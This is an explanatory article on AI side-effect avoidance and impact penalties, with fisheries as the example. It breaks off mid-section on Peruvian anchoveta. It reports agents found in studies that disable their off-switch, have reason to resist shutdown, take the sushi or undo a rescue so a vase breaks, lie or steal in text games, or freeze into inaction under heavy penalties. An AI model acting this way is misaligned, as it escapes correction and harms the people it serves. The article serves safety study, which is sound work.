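# Avoiding side effects when AI optimizes inside ecosystems

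## What counts as a side effect when an AI manages part of an ecosystem?

Side-effect avoidance is a line of AI safety research that deals with systems that do the task their designers set but also change things the designers would have wanted left alone. The usual examples are domestic, such as a robot that goes out shopping and leaves the front door open, letting in wind that knocks over a vase. Ecosystems are a harder case because a change in one species spreads to others, the effects may take years to appear, and some are very hard to undo.

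Suppose a government lets an AI system set the catch limit for hake, a fish that trawlers catch near the seabed. Each year the system receives a survey of the stock (the harvested population, measured by its total weight, or biomass) and decides how many tonnes the fleet may land. The designers score the system only on the tonnes landed.

That score leaves out most of the fleet's effects on the sea. Sea lions and larger fish eat hake, so a bigger catch leaves them less food. The nets also bring up other species, called bycatch, which crews often throw back dead. Trawl gear scrapes the seabed. The score also doesn't measure the ages of the hake. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that many small fish can weigh the same as a few large ones. The biomass can therefore hold steady while the old fish disappear.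 Some changes are slower still. Salmon evolve in response to human activity, and the Norwegian research-news article *Når laksen blir mindre, kan elva oppføre seg annleis* (Forskning.no, 2026) reports that this can affect biodiversity, river management and even floods.

A side effect is a change the system causes that its task did not call for and its designer did not want. In a hake fishery, bycatch is a side effect, but some thinning of the hake stock is not, because catching fish removes them from the sea. The loss of old hake is harder to classify. The task called for catching hake, but a designer who knew how much the big old fish contribute to spawning would have objected. Identifying side effects therefore takes both a survey of the sea and knowledge of what the designer wanted, including wants the designer never wrote down.

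### A fishery as a learning problem

The hake system would probably be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) explains the method for ecologists. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a number, called the reward. The rule that gives an action for each observation is called a policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

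Montealegre-Mora and colleagues built such a problem for walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta lakes in Canada. The state is the number of fish in each of 20 age classes, which the agent never observes. The agent gets a simulated net survey of the biomass and, in some versions, the mean weight of the fish, each with a random error of about 10 percent. Its action is the year's harvest rate.

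The three rewards they tried show how much a designer can vary the way a reward values the catch. All three count only walleye and nothing else in the lake. The first is the weight of the catch, as in the hake case. The second raises each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favors steady fishing. Two years of 10 units each score about 8.0 together, while one year of 20 followed by a year of nothing scores about 6.0. The third counts only fish older than ten, for anglers who want trophies.

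An agent that adds up rewards must also weigh later years against this one. The discount factor, written γ, does that. The agent maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is this year's reward, r₁ next year's, and so on. With γ at 0.95, a tonne landed 20 years from now counts as 0.36 of a tonne today, and a tonne landed in 50 years as 0.08. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues discount future catches in this way, whereas Montealegre-Mora and colleagues simply add up the rewards of 1,000 simulated years. Under either scheme a living fish has no value of its own. It is worth the catch it will later yield, and if the sum stops after a fixed number of years, whatever is still swimming at the end is worth nothing.

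The sum is hard to get right because of feedback, which means that an effect comes back to act on its cause. Catching adults leaves fewer spawners, fewer spawners produce fewer young, and later catches shrink. In the walleye model the number of young varies with αS/(1 + βS), where S is the weight of the spawning fish and α and β are constants. When S is large this expression levels off, and losing some spawners costs few young. When S is small, the young decline almost in step with the spawners. The same tonnage can therefore do little harm in a full lake and ruin a depleted one. (Some ecosystems also have thresholds, levels of pressure beyond which they shift to a different state.)

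Side effects can also be delayed. In the model, walleye face half the full harvest rate at age five, so if a year of overfishing reduces the number of young, the drop takes about five years to appear in the catch. Anglers also catch many walleye before they breed. At age six, the fish face 88 percent of the full harvest rate, but only half of them are mature.

An agent that sets a yearly quota gets one step of experience a year, but agents built on neural networks may need thousands to millions of steps to learn. They therefore train in a simulator, a computer model of the ecosystem that returns a new observation and a reward after each action.

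### Three sources of harm

The hake system could damage the sea for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

An AI's reward may leave out something the designer cares about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the designer's real preferences as a function r\*, which is too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimizes an approximate proxy, r̂. For the hake system, r̂ is tonnes landed, while r\* also includes sea lions and the seabed. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a test for this kind of harm, based on an oracle that finds the best possible policy for any reward function. If the harm would still occur under the oracle's policy, the fault lies in the reward. Better algorithms don't fix this, because they only make the agent more efficient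 at optimizing the wrong reward.

A wrong model of the ecosystem is a separate problem, because an agent trained on it would choose badly even with a perfect reward. A modeller could easily make this mistake with the walleye lakes. Ordinary yearly variation in the number of young follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. With the spread that Montealegre-Mora and colleagues use, a year with ten times the typical number would come less than once in 100 million years. Real walleye lakes have such years far more often, and earlier researchers have credited them with part of the recovery of Alberta's collapsed stocks. The team therefore added a 2.5 percent chance each year of a burst 10 to 30 times the usual size. Without that addition, the agent would have learned to manage lakes where depleted stocks almost never have such a burst.

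Even with a good simulator, some doubt remains about how a real ecosystem would respond. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used their trained agent to generate quotas for Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014, when the real stock fell markedly. The quotas were well below the historical catches, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under them.

An agent can also do harm while it learns. If it learns by trial and error, it may have to overfish to discover what overfishing does. Researchers study this problem as safe exploration. Training in a simulator removes the immediate danger, since the programmer can reset a crashed fish stock, but the agent may then do harm in the real sea if the simulator is wrong.

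AI safety researchers designed impact penalties for cases where the reward leaves out something that matters. Lindner and colleagues, who set safe exploration aside, divide the reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. The task part is relatively easy to write because the designer built the agent for that task. The other part would have to cover everything else that can go wrong. An impact penalty replaces that list by lowering the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. The hake system would then lose reward for starving sea lions even though no one had listed them, provided that its description of the world includes sea lions.

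The approach also assumes, as Lindner and colleagues say, citing earlier work, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a big change is more likely to be bad than good. This is plausible for a living room but doubtful for a sea after decades of overfishing, where the recovery of a depleted fish stock would also be a big change.

Penalties for making states unreachable began in simple simulated worlds, but they still have some influence elsewhere. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate software tools, cites them as background.

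### What AI does in ecosystems today

In fisheries, AI mostly advises. Alberta allocates harvest licences for about 30 walleye lakes by lottery, and managers set each lake's allowable catch from autumn net surveys. The learned harvest rules of Montealegre-Mora and colleagues are research aimed at improving that process and do not set actual catches. On the Pacific coast, Fisheries and Oceans Canada is developing computer vision that counts salmon as they pass through fences, and is training it on footage from Vancouver Island fish ladders to tell sockeye, coho and Chinook apart. *Braiding Indigenous management and computer-vision AI* describes similar counting from video, sonar and aircraft, developed with Indigenous Nations in British Columbia, Alaska and Washington State to inform decisions during the fishing season. In each case, a person decides the catch and may know things about the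 lake or river that the count does not include.

Robots on Norwegian salmon farms now kill salmon lice, small crustaceans that feed on the fishes' blood, mucus and skin and are a serious pest for the industry (Nautilus, *Watch Norway's Lice-Zapping Robots Protect Salmon Farms*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *3,500 laser-armed AI submarine drones patrol Norwegian salmon farms* reports that the drones protect 112 million fish and presents their lasers as an alternative to harsh chemical baths.

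The sorting gate for pink salmon is a more informative case because it concerns wild fish in open rivers. This Pacific species spread to Norway after its introduction in Russia in the mid-twentieth century. Sightings in Norwegian rivers and coastal waters rose from around 12,000 fish in 2017 to just under 600,000 in 2023, according to the County Governor of Troms and Finnmark's *4th International Seminar on Pink salmon in the Barents region* (2025). Norway's main defence is to fence off rivers and lead every ascending fish into a trap, where local crews remove the pink salmon and release the native fish upstream. In 2025, these measures removed about 160,000 pink salmon in Troms and Finnmark, where 44,000 native fish also passed through the crews' hands or gear.

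An AI gate is meant to spare native fish that handling. A fence guides the fish into a tunnel, a camera films them, and software identifies their species. The gate then lets native fish swim on and diverts pink salmon into a cage. Simula's *AI-powered Fish Trap to Protect Norwegian Rivers* describes an early prototype from 2022 as fully autonomous. Three newer prototypes were tested in three rivers in August and September 2025.

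FISHBIO (2026), which built one of these AI gates with the Finnish company Simsonar, reports that it trapped more than 97 percent of the pink salmon and reduced the handling of native fish by 94 percent. These are the maker's own figures, from three days and 550 passages, after weeks of retraining the software on local images. In *Skader på stedegen fisk i vassdrag med tiltak mot pukkellaks*, a Norwegian Veterinary Institute report for the County Governor, Nielsen and Nilsen (2026) call the results promising but see clear limits in how well the gates recognize species and cope with large shoals. They expect crews to do much of the sorting by hand again in 2027. In the river Skallelva, where an AI gate started on 10 July 2025, a count a month later found 344 pink salmon above the trap, though some may have swum up before the gate was running.

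Counting the pink salmon such a gate stops and the native fish it lets upriver unhandled would miss any harm to young Atlantic salmon, which have to get past the fence on their way down to the sea. In the Tana river, where the trap used no AI, researchers put acoustic tags on 195 of these young salmon in 2025 and followed them downstream. The fish tended to swim along the fence instead of straight between the bars. Half of them spent more than an hour and a half there, and one spent 31 days. Preliminary results in the County Governor's seminar report suggest that the fence caused a loss of 12 to 25 percent, on top of heavy losses along the whole route.

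The effect may be smaller in other rivers. Nielsen and Nilsen report that young salmon at Kongsfjordelva seemed to need only a little more time to pass a fence with 25-millimetre gaps. But the Tana result is a side effect in the strict sense, and a gate could sort fish perfectly while the fence around it reduces the population it is meant to protect. The designers also couldn't make such a gate safe by having it do nothing when in doubt. Lindner and colleagues warn that inaction can be disastrous for a system in continuous control, such as a car on a highway. A gate that stays shut while the fence stands keeps the native salmon from their spawning grounds.

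The researchers at the Tana found the loss because they knew when young salmon migrate, had seen some hesitate at the fence in 2023, and then tagged and tracked them. This detailed knowledge was specific to one river and came after the fence. An impact penalty would need to make a system hold back before anyone had such knowledge, only because its actions change a great deal. Can a general rule against large impacts replace detailed knowledge of the ecosystem?

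## How do impact penalties work?

An impact penalty charges the agent for moving the world away from some reference state, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The baseline, s′ₜ₊₁, is the state with which the designer compares it. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and the scale factor λ sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward.

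The formula separates side effects from intended effects by weighing the penalty for an action against the reward it brings. Walking through a vase to cross a room and breaking eggs to make an omelette are both irreversible, but the first only saves a second or two, while the second is necessary for the task. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the time saved, so the agent walks around the vase, but it doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too. In the hake fishery, catching fish is like breaking the eggs, because the task requires it.

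The designer has to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a scale factor. A poor choice can weaken the penalty, or even make the agent do harm that it would not have done without the penalty.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show how it fails otherwise in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares in which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to get to a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized for the difference. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the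 belt. This is called interference, which means acting to prevent a change that the agent did not cause and that has nothing to do with its task.

The inaction baseline removes the problem. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. A simulator computes this state by running the inaction policy ("do nothing") from the starting state. The person also eats the sushi in that simulated world, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

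A second gridworld shows what can go wrong with this baseline. The belt now carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline and adds a penalty at every step. The best plan under this penalty is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

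*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the next baseline also has the vase off the belt. The agent is therefore penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it.

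Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about why the world suits people. Using the starting state means assuming that things are already arranged well. Using inaction means assuming that current processes will keep them that way, and using stepwise inaction means assuming that other agents, such as people, keep rearranging things in response to what the AI does.

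### The deviation measure

One way to measure a deviation is by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor, separate from the one in the task reward. If y is ten steps away and γ is 0.99, R is about 0.90. If no policy ever reaches y, R is 0. Unreachability is then

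d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Once the agent has broken one vase, it cannot return to a baseline in which that vase is whole, so R falls to 0 and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1. Breaking 99 more vases leaves the penalty at 1. If a task requires a single irreversible act, the penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage after that act.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, looks at every state the world could be in and not just at the baseline:

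d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. The formula averages the loss in reachability of each state s compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero.

Suppose a room holds two vases. The world then has four states: both whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach any of the four states. Breaking the left vase makes two of them permanently unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both leaves only one state reachable and raises the penalty to 3/4.

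The penalty grows with the damage, but by less each time. In a room full of vases, breaking k of them incurs a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. This happens because the penalty weights all states equally, and the first few breakages already make most of them unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but it requires some of the knowledge of the designer's preferences that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

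Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. Let Vᵢ(s) be the largest discounted total that an agent starting from s could collect if auxiliary reward i were its only aim. The deviation is the average change in these totals:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|

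Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random. In one world, five of these rewards were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes many different products harder to make.

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to reach its goals. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent gains ability by disabling its own off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent then has more trouble making desirable changes. The penalty is as large for opening up new possibilities as for closing off old ones.

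Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter at all, which is that people may later want something else from the same world. They replace the penalty with an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible:

λ · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Each future task i is to reach some goal state. F(i) is the task's probability, which is set to be the same for all goal states, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach the goal state from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

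On its own, this reward again encourages interference, because the agent can complete future tasks involving sushi only if the sushi is still there. The remedy is again a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. A task that would have become impossible anyway now contributes nothing, whatever the agent does. In a world without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

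### Delayed effects and rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, in midair. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty.

The usual remedy is a rollout, a simulated future. A simulator starts from the actual state and runs the inaction policy forward, then does the same from the baseline state. In one future the vase breaks and in the other it doesn't, and the agent pays for the difference at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues (in the 2018 work) compare them over all later steps. They replace the value V of a state with

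(1 − γ) · (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

where s₀ is the state itself and sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing. Later differences count for less. The method also needs a model that can predict them.

Even with a perfect model, rollouts can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. For example, a shopping robot opens the front door, letting in wind that will break a vase. The rollout correctly predicts the broken vase, and the robot is penalized for it on opening the door. One step later, the baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the earlier penalty, so the robot leaves the door open. With an inaction baseline that starts from the beginning, the vase is intact in the baseline, and the robot has a reason to close the door.

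Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes the effect of its own earlier action. The designer wants the agent to do this, but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the difference is whether the effect being undone was part of the task. They suggest using the inaction baseline and designing the task reward to protect the result, for instance by rewarding the agent for every step at which the rescued vase is whole.

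Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to protect the result may also make the agent ignore the side effects of achieving it. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. And many tasks, such as setting a catch limit every year, have no finished state to reward. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that permits the good kind of offsetting and prevents the bad.

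They also criticize rollouts for assuming that the agent freezes after its current action. If the agent jumps, for example, the rollout leaves out anything it would do to land safely, so a plan whose first step is safe only because of the second will look dangerous.

### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and deviation measure on simple agents that keep a table of how good each action is in each state, training each agent for 10,000 episodes. Besides the two belts, they used a world in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside. Even the longer route is irreversible in the strict sense, because if the agent then pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box from where it started.

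| World and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt, relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Vase belt, relative reachability | Saves the vase | Saves it, then lets it break | Saves the vase |
| Box, relative reachability | Pushes it aside | Pushes it aside | Pushes it aside |
| Box, unreachability | Pushes it into the corner | Pushes it into the corner | Pushes it into the corner |

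The table gives the results with discounting. Attainable utility performed much like relative reachability. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so those two worlds mainly test whether a penalty causes harm. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents harm. There, the agent with no penalty and every agent with the unreachability penalty scored 0, while agents with the other two penalties scored close to 1.

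Turner and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019 with five gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when it used the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses. Each version that changed one of these features failed at least one gridworld. For example, the agent stopped a moving pallet unrelated to its task when the baseline was the starting state, and it disabled its off-switch when the penalty covered only losses.

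Impact penalties quickly become hard to calculate exactly as the number of states grows. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task reward in a world where an agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way. With two boxes, the exact method avoided all side effects. With three, it ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle three boxes, but the agent still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the extra reward.

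### SafeLife

Ecosystems have far more states than a room with three boxes, and they change constantly. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces SafeLife, the standard test most like an ecosystem. It is based on the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Simple patterns can spread, oscillate or collapse after a small disturbance.

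The agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent, and a perfectly safe agent scores 0. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

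Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty that took λ points from the agent for every cell that differed from the baseline, which was the cell's starting state. In environments where nothing moved by itself, the penalty reduced side effects, but the agent also completed less of its task. When the task was to remove patterns, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered the side-effect score from 0.27 to 0.19 and the share of the task completed from 76 to 70 percent. With λ at 2, the side-effect score was 0.10 and the agent completed 53 percent of the task.

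With spawners, the penalty increased side effects. At a λ of only 0.5, disruption of the yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91 because the agent kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state, which is the sushi problem again. At a λ of 1.5, the agent completed 1 percent of its task. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 to 6.7 percent without reducing damage to the green patterns.

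*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of states. For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect from any situation. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its real task, with a penalty for each action that changed that amount compared with doing nothing.

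The table compares these agents with agents that trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Somewhat higher | 28 percent |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63 percent |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111 percent | 39 percent |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75 percent |

The result with spawners matters most here because that world changes by itself. An agent penalized for distance from the starting state usually earned no reward there. On the boards without spawners, the same penalty often prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, though the agent earned less reward. In a world that doesn't change by itself, distance from the starting state is nearly the same as the side-effect score.

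It is not clear why the method works as well as it does. Turner and colleagues expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as they had in the gridworlds, but four or eight did worse than one. The agents in the table also played the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. But even when every episode used a new level, all the versions the researchers tried did less damage than an agent without a penalty. The researchers had not yet tested the method with agents that see only part of the state, as is normal in a fishery.

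### The scale factor

If λ is too low, the agent behaves as if there were no penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In the 2019 gridworlds, the upper limit follows from the formula. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could collect on all the auxiliary rewards if it did nothing. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer collect any of that total. The penalty then equals the whole total, and dividing one by the other gives exactly 1. The task reward for the goal is also 1, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this is negative, and the agent never finishes the task. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 gave the results above. At 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

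Turner and colleagues thought a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent became useful, with little risk of lowering it too far. But Lindner and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Levinstein, warn that the range of useful values can be very small and that a search in fixed steps can skip over it.

Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a careful plan with reward 8 and deviation 0.38, or carry out a careless plan with reward 10 and deviation 0.5. The careful plan beats the careless one only if the penalty weight λ is above 16.7, and beats doing nothing only if λ is below 21.1. A designer who starts λ at 100 and keeps halving it will try 50, 25 and 12.5. The agent does nothing at 25 and chooses the careless plan at 12.5, so the search skips the range in which it would choose the careful one.

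If the careful plan had a deviation of 0.4, no value of λ would select it. In general, the careful plan must cause less deviation per unit of reward than the careless one, and a deviation measure that doesn't track harm doesn't guarantee this. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. One reaction gives off a little toxic waste and another gives off a lot of harmless oxygen. A high λ shuts the plant down, and a low one lets it release the toxic waste. A similar problem arises in chaotic surroundings where every action, even a harmless one, changes the future a great deal, because the careful plan then gets about the same penalty as the careless one.

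Someone also has to choose λ, and its value depends on the units of the reward and the deviation. If the hake reward is in tonnes and the deviation runs from 0 to 1, λ is the number of tonnes of catch the designer would give up to avoid the largest possible deviation.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their gridworld experiments with a method that a fishery manager couldn't use. For each penalty, they tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance function, which represents what the designer really wants. The results show that a good λ existed in those worlds, but not how to find one without access to the true objective. A designer with that access could simply use the objective as the reward.

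### Penalties for language-model agents

Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020. LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss such ideas, lists 56 posts under *Impact Regularization*. About 40 are from those three years, and six are from 2025 or 2026.

The idea has since reached agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but change what goes into it. In place of auxiliary rewards they use overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score. The deviation of action a from a cautious baseline action a₀ is

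Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is.

Their main addition is a way to set λ while the agent works. The designer names a tolerable rate of harm, α. After each step the program observes the harm ℓ and updates the scale factor:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

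The step size η controls how fast λ moves. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.10, a harmful step (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps cancel one harmful step. Updating λ this way removes the need to guess it in advance. If the useful range is narrow, λ will move back and forth across it, and the average of ℓ will be close to the target α.

Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and earned 54.0 points. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate was 12.7 percent and the agent earned 55.5 points. With a target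 of 5 percent, the rate was 6.2 percent and the agent earned 39.5 points, not much more than the 35.0 points it earned by always choosing the most harmless action.

The original impact penalties were attractive partly because they were meant to catch harms that nobody had listed. This method loses that advantage because its overseers look for five named kinds of harm. The program needs a count of violations after every step to adjust λ. It also needs a baseline action that does no harm, which in the games was the action with the fewest violations.

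Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first T steps exceeds α by at most

((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level above which the agent always takes the baseline action. If λ̄ were 1, with λ₀ at 0 and η at 0.1, the average after 100 steps could still be 11 percentage points above the target. For a text game, 100 steps is one session. For a system that sets a yearly catch limit, it is a century. The guarantee also concerns an average, and Overman and Bayati say that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent can stay within its target rate of harm and still cause a collapse, since λ rises only after the damage has occurred.

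## Why did fisheries managed for maximum sustainable yield collapse?

Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is the largest catch that a model predicts a fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock. Many national laws and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea include it. MSY looks like a safer goal for the hake system than tonnes landed this year, because it also counts all later catches. But two of the world's largest fisheries, for Peruvian anchoveta and for the northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador, collapsed in the twentieth century while scientists were advising managers on the basis of MSY or related rules.

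*MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused* (Pauly and Froese, 2020) traces the idea of maximum sustainable yield to a curve that W. M. Chapman published in a US State Department magazine in 1949. The curve showed yield rising with fishing up to a peak and then falling, and it served US diplomacy. The rising side suited American boats that wanted more tuna off Latin America, and the falling side helped keep Japanese boats away from Alaskan salmon. Chapman gave no reason for the curve's shape, but in 1954 M. B. Schaefer supplied a theory based on how populations grow.

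### The logistic model

In Schaefer's model, a stock of biomass B grows each year by

rB(1 − B/K)

where K is the carrying capacity, the biomass that the stock reaches without fishing, and r is the rate at which a very small stock grows. A small stock adds little because it has few fish. A stock close to K also adds little because food and space run short. Growth is fastest in between.

The growth expands to rB − rB²/K. Its slope, r − 2rB/K, is zero when B = K/2, so growth peaks at that stock size. There the stock grows by r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4, a year. This is the MSY, because a fleet that catches exactly the year's growth leaves the stock the same size.

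If r is 0.4 a year and K is 1,000,000 tonnes, the MSY is 100,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500,000 tonnes. At 250,000 or 750,000 tonnes, the stock grows by only 75,000 tonnes a year.

### A quota that is slightly too high

Now suppose managers overestimate the MSY by 10 percent and set a fixed annual quota of 110,000 tonnes when the stock is 500,000 tonnes. Each year, the stock changes by its growth minus the quota.

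| Years of fishing | Stock (tonnes) | Growth in the next year | Quota as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 22 percent |
| 5 | 449,000 | 99,000 | 25 percent |
| 10 | 387,000 | 95,000 | 28 percent |
| 15 | 293,000 | 83,000 | 38 percent |
| 20 | 89,000 | 33,000 | 124 percent |

In the first five years the stock falls by only 10 percent, about as much as the random error of a single survey in the walleye simulations. Growth hardly changes at first because the growth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Later, growth falls every year while the quota stays the same, so the stock declines faster and faster until the fleet catches the last of it in year 22.

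Errors do much less harm under a fixed fishing rate. If the fleet takes a share F of the stock each year, the stock settles at K(1 − F/r), and the catch is highest at F = r/2, which is 0.2 here. With F 10 percent too high, at 0.22, the stock settles at 450,000 tonnes and yields 99,000 tonnes a year, 1 percent below the maximum. When the stock shrinks, the catch shrinks with it, and the decline stops. But managers usually have to turn the rate into a quota, which requires knowing how large the stock is.

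### Slower recovery near the maximum

Real stocks also have good and bad years. In *Harvesting natural populations in a randomly fluctuating environment* (1977), John Beddington and Robert May found that as fishing approaches the MSY level, a population takes longer to recover from a disturbance and catches vary more.

In the logistic model, a stock fished at a constant rate F recovers from a small loss at a rate of r − F. In the example, an unfished stock recovers half of a small loss in 1.7 years, while a stock fished at F = 0.2 takes 3.5 years. The fished stock is therefore more likely to face another bad year before it has recovered from the last one. If the yearly shocks are small and random, the fished stock's percentage swings are typically about 40 percent larger than an unfished stock's, and the catch varies by the same percentage as the stock.

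A fixed quota Q slows recovery far more. The rate at which a small loss fades is then

r√(1 − Q/MSY)

which falls to zero as the quota approaches the MSY. With a quota of 99,000 tonnes, the example stock settles at 550,000 tonnes and takes 17 years to make up half of a small loss. If a run of bad years pushes it below 450,000 tonnes, its growth no longer covers the quota, and it declines to nothing unless someone reduces the catch. With a quota of exactly 100,000 tonnes, any fall below 500,000 starts such a decline. A fixed quota equal to the MSY is therefore sustainable only if nothing ever goes wrong.

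### Peruvian anchoveta

The anchoveta is a small, short-lived fish that feeds in the cold, nutrient-rich water off Peru and northern Chile. In the 1960s it supported the largest fishery in the world, and most of the catch was made into fishmeal. Scientists estimated the sustainable catch at about 9.5 million tonnes a year. Peruvian boats landed about 12 million tonnes in 1970 and about 10 million in 1971.

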